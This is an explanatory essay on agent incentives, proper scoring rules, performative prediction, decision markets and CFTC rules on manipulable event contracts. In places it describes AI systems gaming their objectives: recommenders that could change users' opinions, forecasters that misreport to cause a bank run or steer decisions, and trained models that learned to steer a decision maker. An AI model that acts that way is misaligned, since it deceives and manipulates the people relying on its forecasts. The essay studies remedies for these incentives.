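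A claim that an agent "has an incentive" could mean that the incentive exists under every policy the agent might follow, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy of any kind. The last condition is the easiest to satisfy. To rule out an incentive even in that sense, Carey treats all the other decisions as ordinary chance nodes and applies the graphical test to the remaining one. If there is no path, the agent has no incentive at that decision in any of the four senses.

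Longer time spans tend to add paths from the system's actions to its reward. The user's interests are fixed before the system acts in a diagram of one evening, but over a year, tonight's alert can change those interests, which affects next month's clicks and reward. Carey and colleagues draw a similar diagram for a system that selects social media posts, where the posts affect users' opinions and those opinions affect later clicks. They suggest that more emotional users might be easier to predict, so the system could gain by making users more emotional.

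In that diagram, the system may have a control incentive on both the clicks and the user's opinions. The developer wants it to affect clicks by choosing interesting posts, but not by changing the user's opinions. Designs called path-specific objectives try to keep the first route to the reward and remove the second.

Carey also warns that a test built for one agent can miss incentives when other people respond strategically. If investors learn how a forecasting system generally behaves, they may react to its policy as well as to each answer. A diagram with arrows only from individual answers would omit their reaction to the policy.

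### Intended effects and side effects

An instrumental control incentive describes what the best policies could gain through a variable, but it doesn't establish why a particular agent acted. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention to explain this. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

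In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect it. But he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect, even if he knew it would happen.

We can ask the same question about George Santos's posts on attending the State of the Union. Would he still have asked his followers which suit to wear if the price of his "Yes" contracts had been certain to rise anyway?

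Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain an action. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice donating to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and reduce her taxes, though none of these benefits alone would persuade her. The full definition therefore uses a smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative just as good. The charity also signs Alice up for a newsletter, but removing this outcome from the set makes no difference, so she didn't intend it.

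An earlier definition of intention by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had much the same flaw as the 2019 intervention incentive. Suppose a video recommender gets its highest reward when a user falls asleep with the app running, which the recommender can't cause. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends only the viewing that happens while the user sleeps, because that is the best possible outcome. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the viewing it causes by showing addictive videos, but not the viewing during sleep.

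The graphical test for intention is the same as for an instrumental control incentive, namely whether there is a path from the decision through the outcome to the reward. But intention also depends on the agent's actual policy and its beliefs about the world. Someone who publishes a bankruptcy forecast without realising that lenders will read it may cause the bankruptcy, but doesn't intend it.

Unintended effects can still be large. Carey says an agent has an "impact incentive" on a variable when every optimal policy moves that variable away from some baseline, whether or not the movement helps earn the reward. The graphical test requires only that the decision can affect both the variable and the reward. The notification system may have an impact incentive on the battery, and a recommender may change people's opinions just because the most persuasive videos are also the ones they already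 wanted to watch.

### Looking for the diagram inside a trained model

Ward and colleagues turn their definition into an experiment by fixing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply it to earlier work on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so it didn't intend to collect the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its route.

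They also tried the method on GPT-4, a 2023 language model. When told to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if they had mentioned an apple.

Another trial shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The researchers meant the added sentence to fix only one outcome, but it probably also alerted the model to what the instructions were for, changing what it knew or how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Taken at face value, the test would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed.

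More recent work tries to recover an agent's whole picture of its environment. If we know what earns the reward, we can infer the agent's expectations from its choices. Suppose the notification system gets a fixed reward for staying silent. If it sends a follower the football alert when silence earns 0.35, but not when silence earns 0.45, it is acting as though the chance of a click lies between those figures. We could then change other conditions and see whether the switching point moves, to learn which of them the system treats as causes of a click.

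*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a general theorem of this kind by Richens and Everitt. If an agent stays close to the best achievable reward after every local change to its environment, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that matters to its reward. The model becomes more accurate as the shortfall in reward shrinks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that recovers an agent's predictions of how its environment changes, and shows that the result improves as the agent gets better or can pursue more complex goals.

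These results are encouraging, but I don't think they let us infer an unknown agent's incentives from its behaviour. A causal influence diagram needs both the agent's goal and its world model, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the world model from a known goal, and older methods recover the goal from a known world model. Testing an agent under every relevant change is also much harder outside a simulation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what observers can infer about an agent's choices in unfamiliar settings, even if the agent acts on a consistent causal model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that differences between an agent's internal model and its environment further limit what its behaviour can reveal about its goals.

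Those differences also matter for training. A diagram recovered from the agent describes what it might do on purpose, but training can also strengthen behaviour whose link to the reward is missing from the agent's own model.

### What if the diagram is wrong?

The graphical test assumes that somebody can draw the right graph. Carey's main reply is that designers often know which arrows to draw, even if they don't know how large the effects are, because many of the arrows follow from their own choices. The developer of the notification system decides what it observes, which alerts it can send and what enters the log. A developer with plenty of experimental data may instead be able to calculate the effects directly, without the graphical test.

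Causal assumptions can't be avoided entirely, however. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, cites a result that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model. Anyone who says that a trader or an AI system has no reason to steer an outcome is already assuming something about what affects what. A causal diagram at least makes those assumptions explicit, so other people can dispute them.

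I find this a convincing argument for drawing diagrams, but a less convincing one for trusting them. An unnecessary arrow can cause a false alarm, and a missing one can make a dangerous arrangement look safe. Adding every arrow anyone can imagine would avoid the second mistake, but then almost no arrangement would pass the test.

Even the physical facts don't settle how much of a system counts as the agent. Carey describes a system that learns to estimate the total future reward from each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole system as the agent, it has a possible control incentive on the future state of its environment, but if we treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the effect on that state is a side effect. The system's behavior and any harm it does are the same either way.

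The choice of decision node matters just as much. The forecaster's diagram above has no path through the station's record because its only decision is what to announce. If the decision node covered everything the forecaster could do that evening, it would include pouring water into the station's rain gauge. The diagram would then need an arrow from the decision to the record, and the forecaster would have a possible incentive to tamper with it.

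## Does paying for accuracy still work when the forecaster can act?

A causal diagram can show that a weather forecaster might gain by pouring water into the station's rain gauge, but not how much, because the size of the gain depends on the payment formula.

### What a proper scoring rule rewards

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters who can't affect an event do best by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. One common version charges the forecaster a quadratic loss of (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the event's true probability is p, the expected loss is

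expected loss = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the penalty for misreporting, and it disappears when r equals p. The second part remains even for an honest and perfectly informed forecaster, because the event is uncertain. Forecasters who can't affect the event can reduce only the first part, so they do best by reporting honestly. The ability to affect the event lets a forecaster reduce the second part too, by making the result more certain.

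Suppose a forecaster honestly puts an event at 50%, for an expected loss of 0.25. If the forecaster can force the event to happen, reporting 100% and then forcing it cuts the loss to 0. If each point of loss costs the forecaster $1,000, forcing the event is profitable whenever it costs less than $250. Reporting 0% and preventing the event would also cut the loss to 0, so the forecaster will choose whichever is cheaper.

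Weaker influence can be worth very little. Raising the chance from 50% to 60% reduces the expected loss only from 0.25 to 0.24, while raising it from 80% to 90% reduces the loss from 0.16 to 0.09.

Changing the scoring formula can't remove the problem entirely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery about G(p), the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. Under any strictly proper rule, the graph of G curves upwards everywhere. A forecaster would be indifferent to changes in p only if the graph were flat. So every rule that strictly rewards honesty also gives a higher expected score at some probabilities than at others, and the highest is always at 0 or 1.

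Forecasters who can act may still report honestly. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies workers who forecast their own behaviour. In its example, a worker states how likely she is to take a photograph in the daytime rather than at night, then decides the next day after seeing the weather. She prefers daytime if it is sunny (a 70% chance) and night if it rains (10%), and has no preference if it is cloudy (20%). If she tossed a coin on cloudy days, she would work in the daytime 80% of the time. But under a strictly proper rule that pays up to 5 units, she does best to forecast 90% and choose daytime whenever it is cloudy.

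Her forecast is honest, and Oka and colleagues proved that the best forecast always matches the worker's later behaviour if the rule is strictly proper. But the payment has changed that behaviour. If the maximum payment is 10 units, she does best to forecast with certainty that she will work in the daytime, and then to do so even when it rains, although working at night is then worth 8 units more to her. This may suit an employer who wants predictable workers, but the forecast doesn't show what she would have done without the payment.

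### When does it pay a trader to act?

A trader buys 1,000 contracts at 10 cents each, and each pays $1 if an event happens. If the event has a 10% chance, the expected payout is $100, which just covers the cost. If the trader can make the event certain, the payout becomes $1,000, so acting is worth $900. For someone holding N one-dollar contracts, outcome manipulation pays when

N × Δp > C + F

Here Δp is the increase in the event's probability, C is the cost of acting, and F is the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the punishment). Suppose acting costs $50 and carries a 5% risk of a $5,000 fine. The right-hand side is then $300, so making the event certain is profitable. Raising its chance from 10% to 30% would be unprofitable because it would gain only $200.

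Position size matters because the cost of acting often doesn't depend on how many contracts the trader holds. Saying a word in a speech takes the same effort with 10,000 contracts as with ten. In this example, a trader who can make the event certain breaks even at about 333 contracts.

The purchase price doesn't appear in the condition, because the trader has already spent that money. It does affect how many contracts a given budget buys:

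| Chance before acting | Quadratic loss avoided by forcing the event | Gain on $100 of "Yes" contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | $900 |
| 50% | 0.25 | $100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | $11 |

A forecaster facing a quadratic loss gains most by forcing an event that is about as likely as not, while a trader with a fixed budget gains most by forcing an unlikely one, at least if buying the contracts doesn't raise their price too much.

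A similar condition applies to settlement manipulation. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) builds on a 1992 model by Kumar and Seppi, in which a trader takes a position in a derivative and then trades the underlying asset to move the settlement price. The trader profits when the gain on the derivative exceeds the cost of moving the price.

### When several traders can act

The profit condition covers one person acting alone, but employees who bet on their company's projects may all be able to affect the result. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models employees who trade contracts on whether a project will meet its deadline. They start with different opinions, receive private information, and can each pay to make success more or less likely. Larger changes in the odds cost disproportionately more, and all the employees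 know that the others can influence the result too.

Employees who hold more "Yes" than "No" contracts help the project, and those who hold more "No" harm it. Their efforts partly cancel out, so some of the money they spend is wasted. With two equally cautious traders, the efforts cancel completely only when the market price is 50 cents. Their combined effect helps the project below that price and harms it above.

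This happens because the same effort changes a probability more when it is near 50%. In the model, a push that raises a 50% chance to 62% would raise a 10% chance only to about 15%. When the price is low, the optimist's estimate is closer to 50% than the pessimist's, so the optimist expects the same push to have more effect and pushes harder. The net push never moves the price past 50 cents.

The price in this model is still a sensible estimate of the project's chances, but those chances now include the effect of the employees' manipulation. A manager who opens the market to learn whether the project is on schedule therefore also changes the chance that it is. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that traders ignore the effect of their own trades on the price, an assumption they concede may be unrealistic. They also expect that manipulation would make the price harder to read as a probability if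 traders had other attitudes to risk.

Traders can also push the outcome in the same direction. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, works out how two traders, Alice and Bob, split the profit when they trade a contract that pays the average of their own votes. The market uses a proper scoring rule to pay each trader for improving on the previous price.

Under the quadratic rule, Alice raises the price from 50 to 75 cents, which commits her to voting yes. Bob can vote yes and raise the price to $1, for a gain of (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. He can also vote no, which makes the average vote one half, and return the price to 50 cents, for a gain of (0.75 − 0.5)² = 0.0625. If Alice raised the price above 75 cents, Bob would earn more by voting against her, so she raises it no higher. If Bob votes yes, she earns 0.1875, three quarters of the total profit.

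Alice will do this even if Bob probably won't trade. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's private information favours "yes", she sets the collusive price if his chance of trading is above about 4.6%. Voting costs them nothing in the model and nobody punishes them, so both C and F are zero. Each also controls half the outcome, which makes this close to a worst case. Alice and Bob can both gain because whoever funds the market pays their profit, whereas Ottaviani and Sørensen's employees bet against each other.

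### Payments that don't reward sabotage

An employer who wants honest forecasts of a product launch could pay employees in a way that makes sabotage unprofitable. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) works out which proper scoring rules do this. It calls them "principal-aligned", where the principal is the person who pays for the forecast.

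A bonus for success shows how such a rule can work. Under quadratic loss alone, an employee who gives the launch a 30% chance expects to lose 0.21. Sabotaging it and forecasting 0% would avoid the whole loss. Now add a bonus of 1 if the launch succeeds. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty is still the best report, and an honest employee's expected payment is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected payment now rises with the chance of success. At a 30% chance of success, the employee expects 0.09, and sabotage would reduce that to 0. A bonus of 0.5 would be too small, because the same employee would expect to lose 0.06 and could avoid that loss by sabotaging the launch.

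The employer could save money by shrinking the bonus and the accuracy payments together, but employees would then have little reason to think about their forecasts. In an erratum, Shi and colleagues measure how much reason they have with a minimum incentive, c. For any fixed number someone might submit without thinking, an honest report must earn at least c more at some true probability. For the quadratic rule, c is 0.25.

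In the worst case, any principal-aligned mechanism with n forecasters costs on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one. An ordinary market can limit its total payout by paying each trader only for improving on the last price. But if any of 100 employees could sabotage the launch, each needs a large enough stake in its success to make sabotage unprofitable.

The employer also has to know which outcome is harmful. That is easy for a product launch, but an exchange listing a contract on the word "tariff" has no obvious reason to prefer either result. The bonus also gives employees a new reason to have the launch recorded as a success, whether or not the product works. An employee with a large enough bet against the launch elsewhere would still gain by sabotaging it.

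### When the forecast itself changes the event

The published bankruptcy forecast in the previous section is an example of performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues named in 2020. That forecaster could only answer "fail" or "survive", but one who can report any probability may also have a reason to lie about it.

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability, r, of a run on a bank. Readers then decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

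f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

If the system publishes 10%, 60% or 90%, the true probability matches the forecast. These fixed points of f are the only honest forecasts available.

An honest forecast of a 10% chance of a bank run has an expected quadratic loss of 0.09. If the system instead publishes 100%, the true probability becomes 94.6% and the expected loss is only 0.054, the lowest it can achieve. A system that minimises its loss would therefore announce that a run is certain, which would overstate the probability by more than five points and make the run very likely.

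Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good forecast. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better against the probability that the original forecast produced. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. A forecast is performatively optimal if it scores best when each possible forecast is scored against the probability it would itself produce. In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% are stable, but 100% is optimal.

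The best-scoring report usually differs from the honest one because a small lie barely lowers the score. Under the quadratic rule, misreporting by one percentage point lowers the expected score by only 0.0001, and the lie can easily shift the event enough to raise the score by more than that. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper rule and any forecast short of certainty, there is a case in which that forecast is the only honest one but another report scores better. If the relationship between forecasts and events varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

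They also proved a limit on how inaccurate the best-scoring report can be:

distance between report and true probabilities ≤ L_f × L_G / γ

L_f is the most that the true probabilities can move per unit of change in the report. L_G is the fastest rate at which an honest forecaster's expected score changes with the probabilities, and γ measures how sharply the rule penalises misreporting. For a yes-or-no event under the quadratic rule, the error is at most half of L_f.

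Suppose each percentage point in the forecast moves the true probability by a fifth of a point, and 87.5% is the only honest forecast, meaning the only one that matches the probability it produces. Reporting 100% instead raises the true probability to 90% and reduces the expected loss from 0.109 to 0.100. That report is off by 10 points, exactly the limit. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, which used random mathematical functions rather than real forecasts, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

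For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the payer likes, but it makes the stakes very uneven. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an expert could earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds but only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate for yes-or-no events, under specific assumptions about how the true probability responds to the forecast.

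Another remedy is to train the forecaster without letting it take into account its effect on the event. The trainer publishes a forecast, observes what happens, adjusts the forecast to fit the results, and repeats. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a fixed point, where the forecast matches the probability that results from publishing it, so the final forecast is honest. In the bank example, a system that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%. The training doesn't push the system to cause a bank run, but starting above 60% can still lead it to publish a forecast that makes one likely.

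Sometimes no honest forecast exists. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) describes a case in which officials intervene if a forecast exceeds 50%. The event has a 25% chance if they intervene and an 80% chance if they don't. Any forecast above 50% is therefore too high, and any forecast of 50% or less is too low. Similarly, a forecast of many infections in an epidemic can turn out wrong because it leads to a lockdown.

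### Forecasting each option separately

The officials could ask for two forecasts instead of one, such as "25% if you intervene and 80% if you don't", which are correct whatever the officials decide. Boeken and colleagues proved that correct forecasts of this kind are guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the event solely through the decision. If the published figures also frightened people into staying at home, the officials would have to include that response in the conditions.

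In a decision market, people trade on the result of each option, and the decision maker uses the prices to choose one. The exchange cancels the contracts on the rejected options, because nobody can observe what would have happened. This arrangement gives forecasters a new way to gain from lying.

Suppose a company will choose whichever of two plans a forecaster says is more likely to succeed. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the company chooses plan A and the forecaster's expected quadratic loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that plan A has only a 20% chance and reports plan B honestly, the company chooses plan B and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The company never tries plan A, so it never discovers the lie.

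The probabilities come from an example by Othman and Sandholm (2010), who used a logarithmic scoring rule. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, summarises their more general result. If a company has one forecaster and always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee an honest forecast for the best option.

One solution is to choose at random, giving every option at least a small chance. The company then divides each score by the probability with which it chose that option. If it chooses plan A with probability 0.99 and plan B with probability 0.01, the forecaster's expected score is

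0.99 × (score on A / 0.99) + 0.01 × (score on B / 0.01) = score on A + score on B

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing them. But the company must actually carry out plan B 1% of the time, and when it does, it must multiply the score by 100. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to choosing a terrible option at random. Training an AI system with very small probabilities also requires enormous amounts of data.

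The company could instead give the forecaster a share in its success. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an arrangement in which an expert recommends an action and forecasts its results. If the expert's pay depends on the company's success, the expert has no reason to understate plan A's prospects. But if pay depends only on success, forecasting 90% for plan A earns as much as forecasting 50%, since both lead the company to choose it. Boeken and colleagues show that a small additional payment for accuracy can give the expert a reason to forecast the chosen plan's results accurately. The company still has to put everything it cares about into the payment formula, which may be much harder than judging the options once it has seen the forecasts.

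Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to remove the p(1 − p) part of the quadratic loss. The company would compare the forecast, r, with an estimate of the event's probability, p, instead of its outcome, and charge only for (r − p)². Making the event more predictable would then earn nothing. Estimating p requires at least two independent observations of each option the company might choose after receiving the forecast. This could work for a medical forecast that applies to thousands of patients, but not for a single election.

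Under the new formula, a forecaster who can act still has an incentive to force the event, though a smaller one, because forcing it is a way to know its probability. Suppose the forecaster can't tell whether the true chance is 30% or 70% and reports 50%. The expected loss is 0.04, and forcing the event would reduce it to 0.

None of these payments for accuracy removes a forecaster's outside interest in the decision. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues consider traders who may distort a market's prediction because they care what the decision maker does with it. A supplier that would profit from plan B could buy contracts on the plan's success, even at a loss, and those purchases could change which plan the company carries out.

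Other traders may not fully correct the price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly chose whether to bet the price up five percentage points, bet it down five points, or leave it alone in 817 markets on the platform Manifold. The effects of the bets were still visible after 60 days, though they had partly faded, and they faded more in markets with more traders. A five-point change could easily affect the choice between two plans with similar prospects.

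Decision makers may also overreact to the risk of manipulation. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which managers underused the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to hire at least two forecasters and pay each for being more accurate than the others:

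forecaster's score = own accuracy score − average accuracy score of the others

The scores always add up to zero, so if one forecaster steers the company towards a more predictable plan, everyone's accuracy improves and the gain cancels out.

In the simplest version, the company believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each plan. Suppose one forecaster honestly gives plan A a 50% chance and the other falsely claims 20%. The company still chooses plan A. The liar's expected loss is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar's expected net score is −0.09. If both claimed 20%, either could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. Exaggerating plan B's chances would also fail, because the company would try plan B and an honest rival would score higher.

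Hudson proved that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the company chooses its preferred plan and receives honest forecasts for it in every equilibrium, meaning every situation where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The forecasters have no strong reason to be accurate about the rejected plans, though they have no reason to lie about them either. If the company wants good forecasts for some of the rejected plans, it has to give each of those plans some chance of being chosen, but it never has to include one it would consider disastrous.

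In equilibrium, every forecaster expects a score of zero, so human experts would need a separate fee. The extra cost is smaller for AI systems because a developer can use two predictions from the same model.

Hudson tested this in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the simulated decision maker towards predictable actions. Their predictions became more accurate for the actions it chose but less accurate across all eight, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and results continued to improve. In models that had already learned to steer, zero-sum training with two different predictions reduced steering faster than training that left out the forecast's effect on the decision.

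A commenter on *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* pointed out that zero-sum scoring removes only the incentive to make outcomes easier to predict, so a forecaster might still have other reasons to influence the decision. Zero-sum scoring also doesn't remove that incentive when a forecaster can act in secret. Suppose two forecasters both put an event at 50%, and one of them can force it to happen without the other knowing. That forecaster reports 100%, forces the event and has a loss of 0, while the rival has a loss of 0.25. The forecaster gains 0.25 relative to the rival, the same amount that a forecaster working alone would gain from the action.

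## How does US law test whether an event contract can be manipulated?

No payment formula can stop someone who can secretly force an event, so it matters a lot which events an exchange offers. The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, addresses this in three places. One of its definitions depends on whether the parties to a contract control the event. A rule for exchanges, Core Principle 3, depends on how easily anyone could manipulate the contract. A provision known as the special rule lets the CFTC block contracts on a short list of activities, such as war and gaming. On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on how it will use this power.

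### Events beyond the parties' control

US law defines a category called an "excluded commodity", which includes interest rates, currencies and inflation indexes. An event also qualifies if it has a financial, commercial or economic consequence and is "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract, agreement, or transaction".

Congress wrote this definition in 2000, when it excluded many private deals between large institutions from most of the CFTC's oversight. The wording makes sense for those deals. For example, an insurer might agree to pay an electric utility if July is unusually cool. Each company knows who the other is, and both can see before signing that neither controls the temperature. If the utility asked for a contract that paid whenever its own power plant shut down, the insurer would notice that the utility could trigger the payment itself.

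Strangers buy and sell the same contract on an exchange, so the speech contract could stop meeting the condition as soon as the speaker buys one. The exchange can't check for this when it lists the contract, because the contract has no parties yet.

The wording also leaves gaps. A speechwriter can make a politician much more likely to say "tariff" without strictly controlling whether the word is said, and a politician who tells a cousin which contract to buy isn't a party to the cousin's contract.

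The clause only helps to define a category and does not forbid anything. An event contract can also come under the CFTC's authority as a "swap". In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC points to the definition of a swap, which includes a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". That definition has no condition about control, so a politician's contract on their own speech could still be a swap.

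Read literally, the clause would take away one of the CFTC's powers to block a contract just when somebody could rig it, which Congress can hardly have intended. The special rule applies only to contracts in excluded commodities, so if a party's control over an event takes the event out of that category, the CFTC can't use the rule to block the contract.

### Core Principle 3

A registered exchange has to follow 23 core principles (O'Boyle, 2026, *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions Of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk*). The third is the law's main protection against manipulable contracts. It allows the exchange to list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation". This covers every contract on the exchange, whether on corn, interest rates or speeches, regardless of who holds it.

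Core Principle 3 bars only contracts that are "readily" susceptible to manipulation. That qualifier matters because someone with enough money and nerve could manipulate almost anything. A trader could hire cloud-seeding aircraft to affect a rain contract, but the flights would be expensive, conspicuous and quite likely to fail, so the principle can still allow such a contract.

Appendix C to Part 38 of the CFTC's regulations gives guidance on how an exchange can show compliance. It deals mostly with futures on goods and financial prices. For a cash-settled contract, the exchange should consider the size and liquidity of the market behind the settlement price. A price that comes from very few transactions or people is a warning sign. If the exchange gets its price by surveying dealers, it should survey at least four independent firms, or at least eight if the firms trade for their own accounts.

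Those numbers limit how much any one firm can move the settlement price. If that price is a simple average, a dealer who reports a price $1 too high raises the average by 25 cents in a survey of four and 12.5 cents in a survey of eight. Dealers who trade have a reason to misreport, so the exchange needs to survey more of them.

This test has to be adapted for events, because something like a speech has no underlying market or prices to survey. The nearest equivalent of the number of dealers is the number of people whose actions decide the event, and that of a reliable price is a reliable record. For the rain contract, the reliability of the record matters more, so the exchange would want to know who has access to the gauge and whether neighbouring stations would expose a false reading. For the speech contract, a recording makes the record easy to check, but a single person decides the event.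 Core Principle 3 therefore covers both outcome manipulation and settlement manipulation, and a contract can be much less vulnerable to one than to the other.

An exchange can also make manipulation less profitable by limiting how many contracts each trader may hold. Another core principle requires such limits where necessary and appropriate. The trader in the earlier example, who broke even at about 333 contracts, could not have profited under a limit of 300 unless they used more than one account or exchange.

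### Exchanges certify their own contracts

The exchange is the first to judge whether its contract satisfies Core Principle 3. O'Boyle reports that, in practice, all prediction-market contracts reach the public through self-certification. The exchange tells the CFTC that it plans to list a new type of contract, supplies the terms and an explanation, and certifies that the contract complies with the law. If the CFTC doesn't object before the listing date, trading can begin without the agency's formal approval.

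The filing has to reach the CFTC only one business day before listing. The exchange earns fees from the trading that follows, so it has an interest in reaching a favourable conclusion.

Before 2000, exchanges needed approval for new contracts and had to show that each had an economic purpose, such as a likely use by businesses to hedge their risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) reports that the CFTC now describes this test as controversial, hard to administer and of limited use in deciding which contracts to prohibit. The test would have excluded some easily manipulated contracts by accident, such as those on whether a politician will say a particular word, because few businesses need to hedge that risk.

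A single filing can also cover many events, because exchanges usually certify a template with blanks for the details. A template for "Will this person say this word?" could cover both a president's address, which dozens of officials may have reviewed, and a comedian's podcast that nobody has reviewed. The two contracts would have the same wording but very different exposure to manipulation. CFTC staff have told exchanges that a broad filing should explain how each type of contract it covers would comply with the core principles and which data would settle it.

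### Onions and box-office receipts

Congress has sometimes skipped this kind of judgment and removed a whole subject from the market. The CFTC notes in the June proposal that the statutory definition of a commodity includes practically all goods, services, rights and interests, except onions and motion picture box-office receipts. Both were excluded partly out of fear of manipulation.

Onion futures traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in the 1950s. In late 1955, Vincent Kosuga, an onion grower from New York, and Sam Siegel, a Chicago produce dealer, bought nearly all the onions in Chicago. They then used futures to bet that the price would fall and flooded the market with onions. The price of a 50-pound bag fell from $2.75 in August 1955 to about 10 cents in March 1956. Congress banned onion futures in 1958, partly because of the manipulation and partly because growers had complained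 that speculation made prices swing.

The onion market was easy to corner because it was small and the crop didn't keep, so a couple of people could control most of what Appendix C calls the deliverable supply. But traders have cornered other commodities without Congress banning futures on them, and a cap on holdings or closer supervision might have addressed this weakness in the onion market.

In June 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on the box-office receipts of new films. The film industry objected, partly because it feared manipulation. A studio could influence the receipts, because it chooses how many cinemas will open a film and how much to spend on advertising. It could also influence the reported figures, because it helps to produce the early ones. In July 2010 Congress banned the contracts in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that also created the special rule.

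A studio also has more reason than any other business to hedge against a flop. The ban removed the risk of manipulation, but it also stopped studios from using the contracts to hedge. It applies equally to traders with no connection to the film industry.

### Injuries, referees and final scores

The CFTC's Division of Market Oversight took a less drastic approach in an advisory to exchanges on March 12, 2026. It reminded them of Core Principle 3 and gave examples of sports contracts with "a heightened potential for manipulation or price distortion". These included contracts on injuries to individual players, unsportsmanlike conduct and fights, and contracts that depend on the action of one person or a small group, such as a referee's decisions.

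O'Boyle points out that no registered market offered contracts on those actions at the time. The examples also left out the more familiar contracts on a player's points or yardage, although that player's actions largely determine those too.

Staff were more comfortable with contracts on the combined performance of many people over a long period of play. They reasoned that the number of people and the length of play usually make the result hard to manipulate "without material cost or substantial risk of detection".

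As described earlier, manipulation is profitable when N × Δp > C + F. A broad outcome reduces Δp and tends to raise both C and F.

Suppose a baseball pitcher secretly owns 1,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the first pitch of the game misses the strike zone. If first pitches normally miss 40% of the time, throwing wide on purpose raises the chance to nearly 100%, which adds about $600 to the pitcher's expected payout. One wide pitch does the pitcher almost no harm, and nobody will find it suspicious, because pitchers miss all the time.

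If the 1,000 contracts instead paid out when the pitcher's team lost, pitching badly might raise the chance of a loss from 50% to 65%, which would be worth $150. The pitcher would have to perform poorly for several innings in front of coaches who could bring on a replacement, and might damage a valuable career.

Staff asked exchanges to assess their settlement data. They also encouraged exchanges to contact sports leagues before certifying a contract, arrange to share information with the leagues and use official data. Leagues keep lists of restricted people and investigate suspicious play, which makes manipulation easier to detect, but a contract on a podcast has no comparable organization to do this.

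### A presumption against mention markets

On September 22, 2026, the same division issued an advisory on contracts outside sports. According to *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts* (2026), it applies to contracts on whether someone will say certain words, attend or appear at an event, or otherwise interact with another person. The definition covers more than mentions, and it includes the contracts that George Santos traded on his own attendance at the State of the Union.

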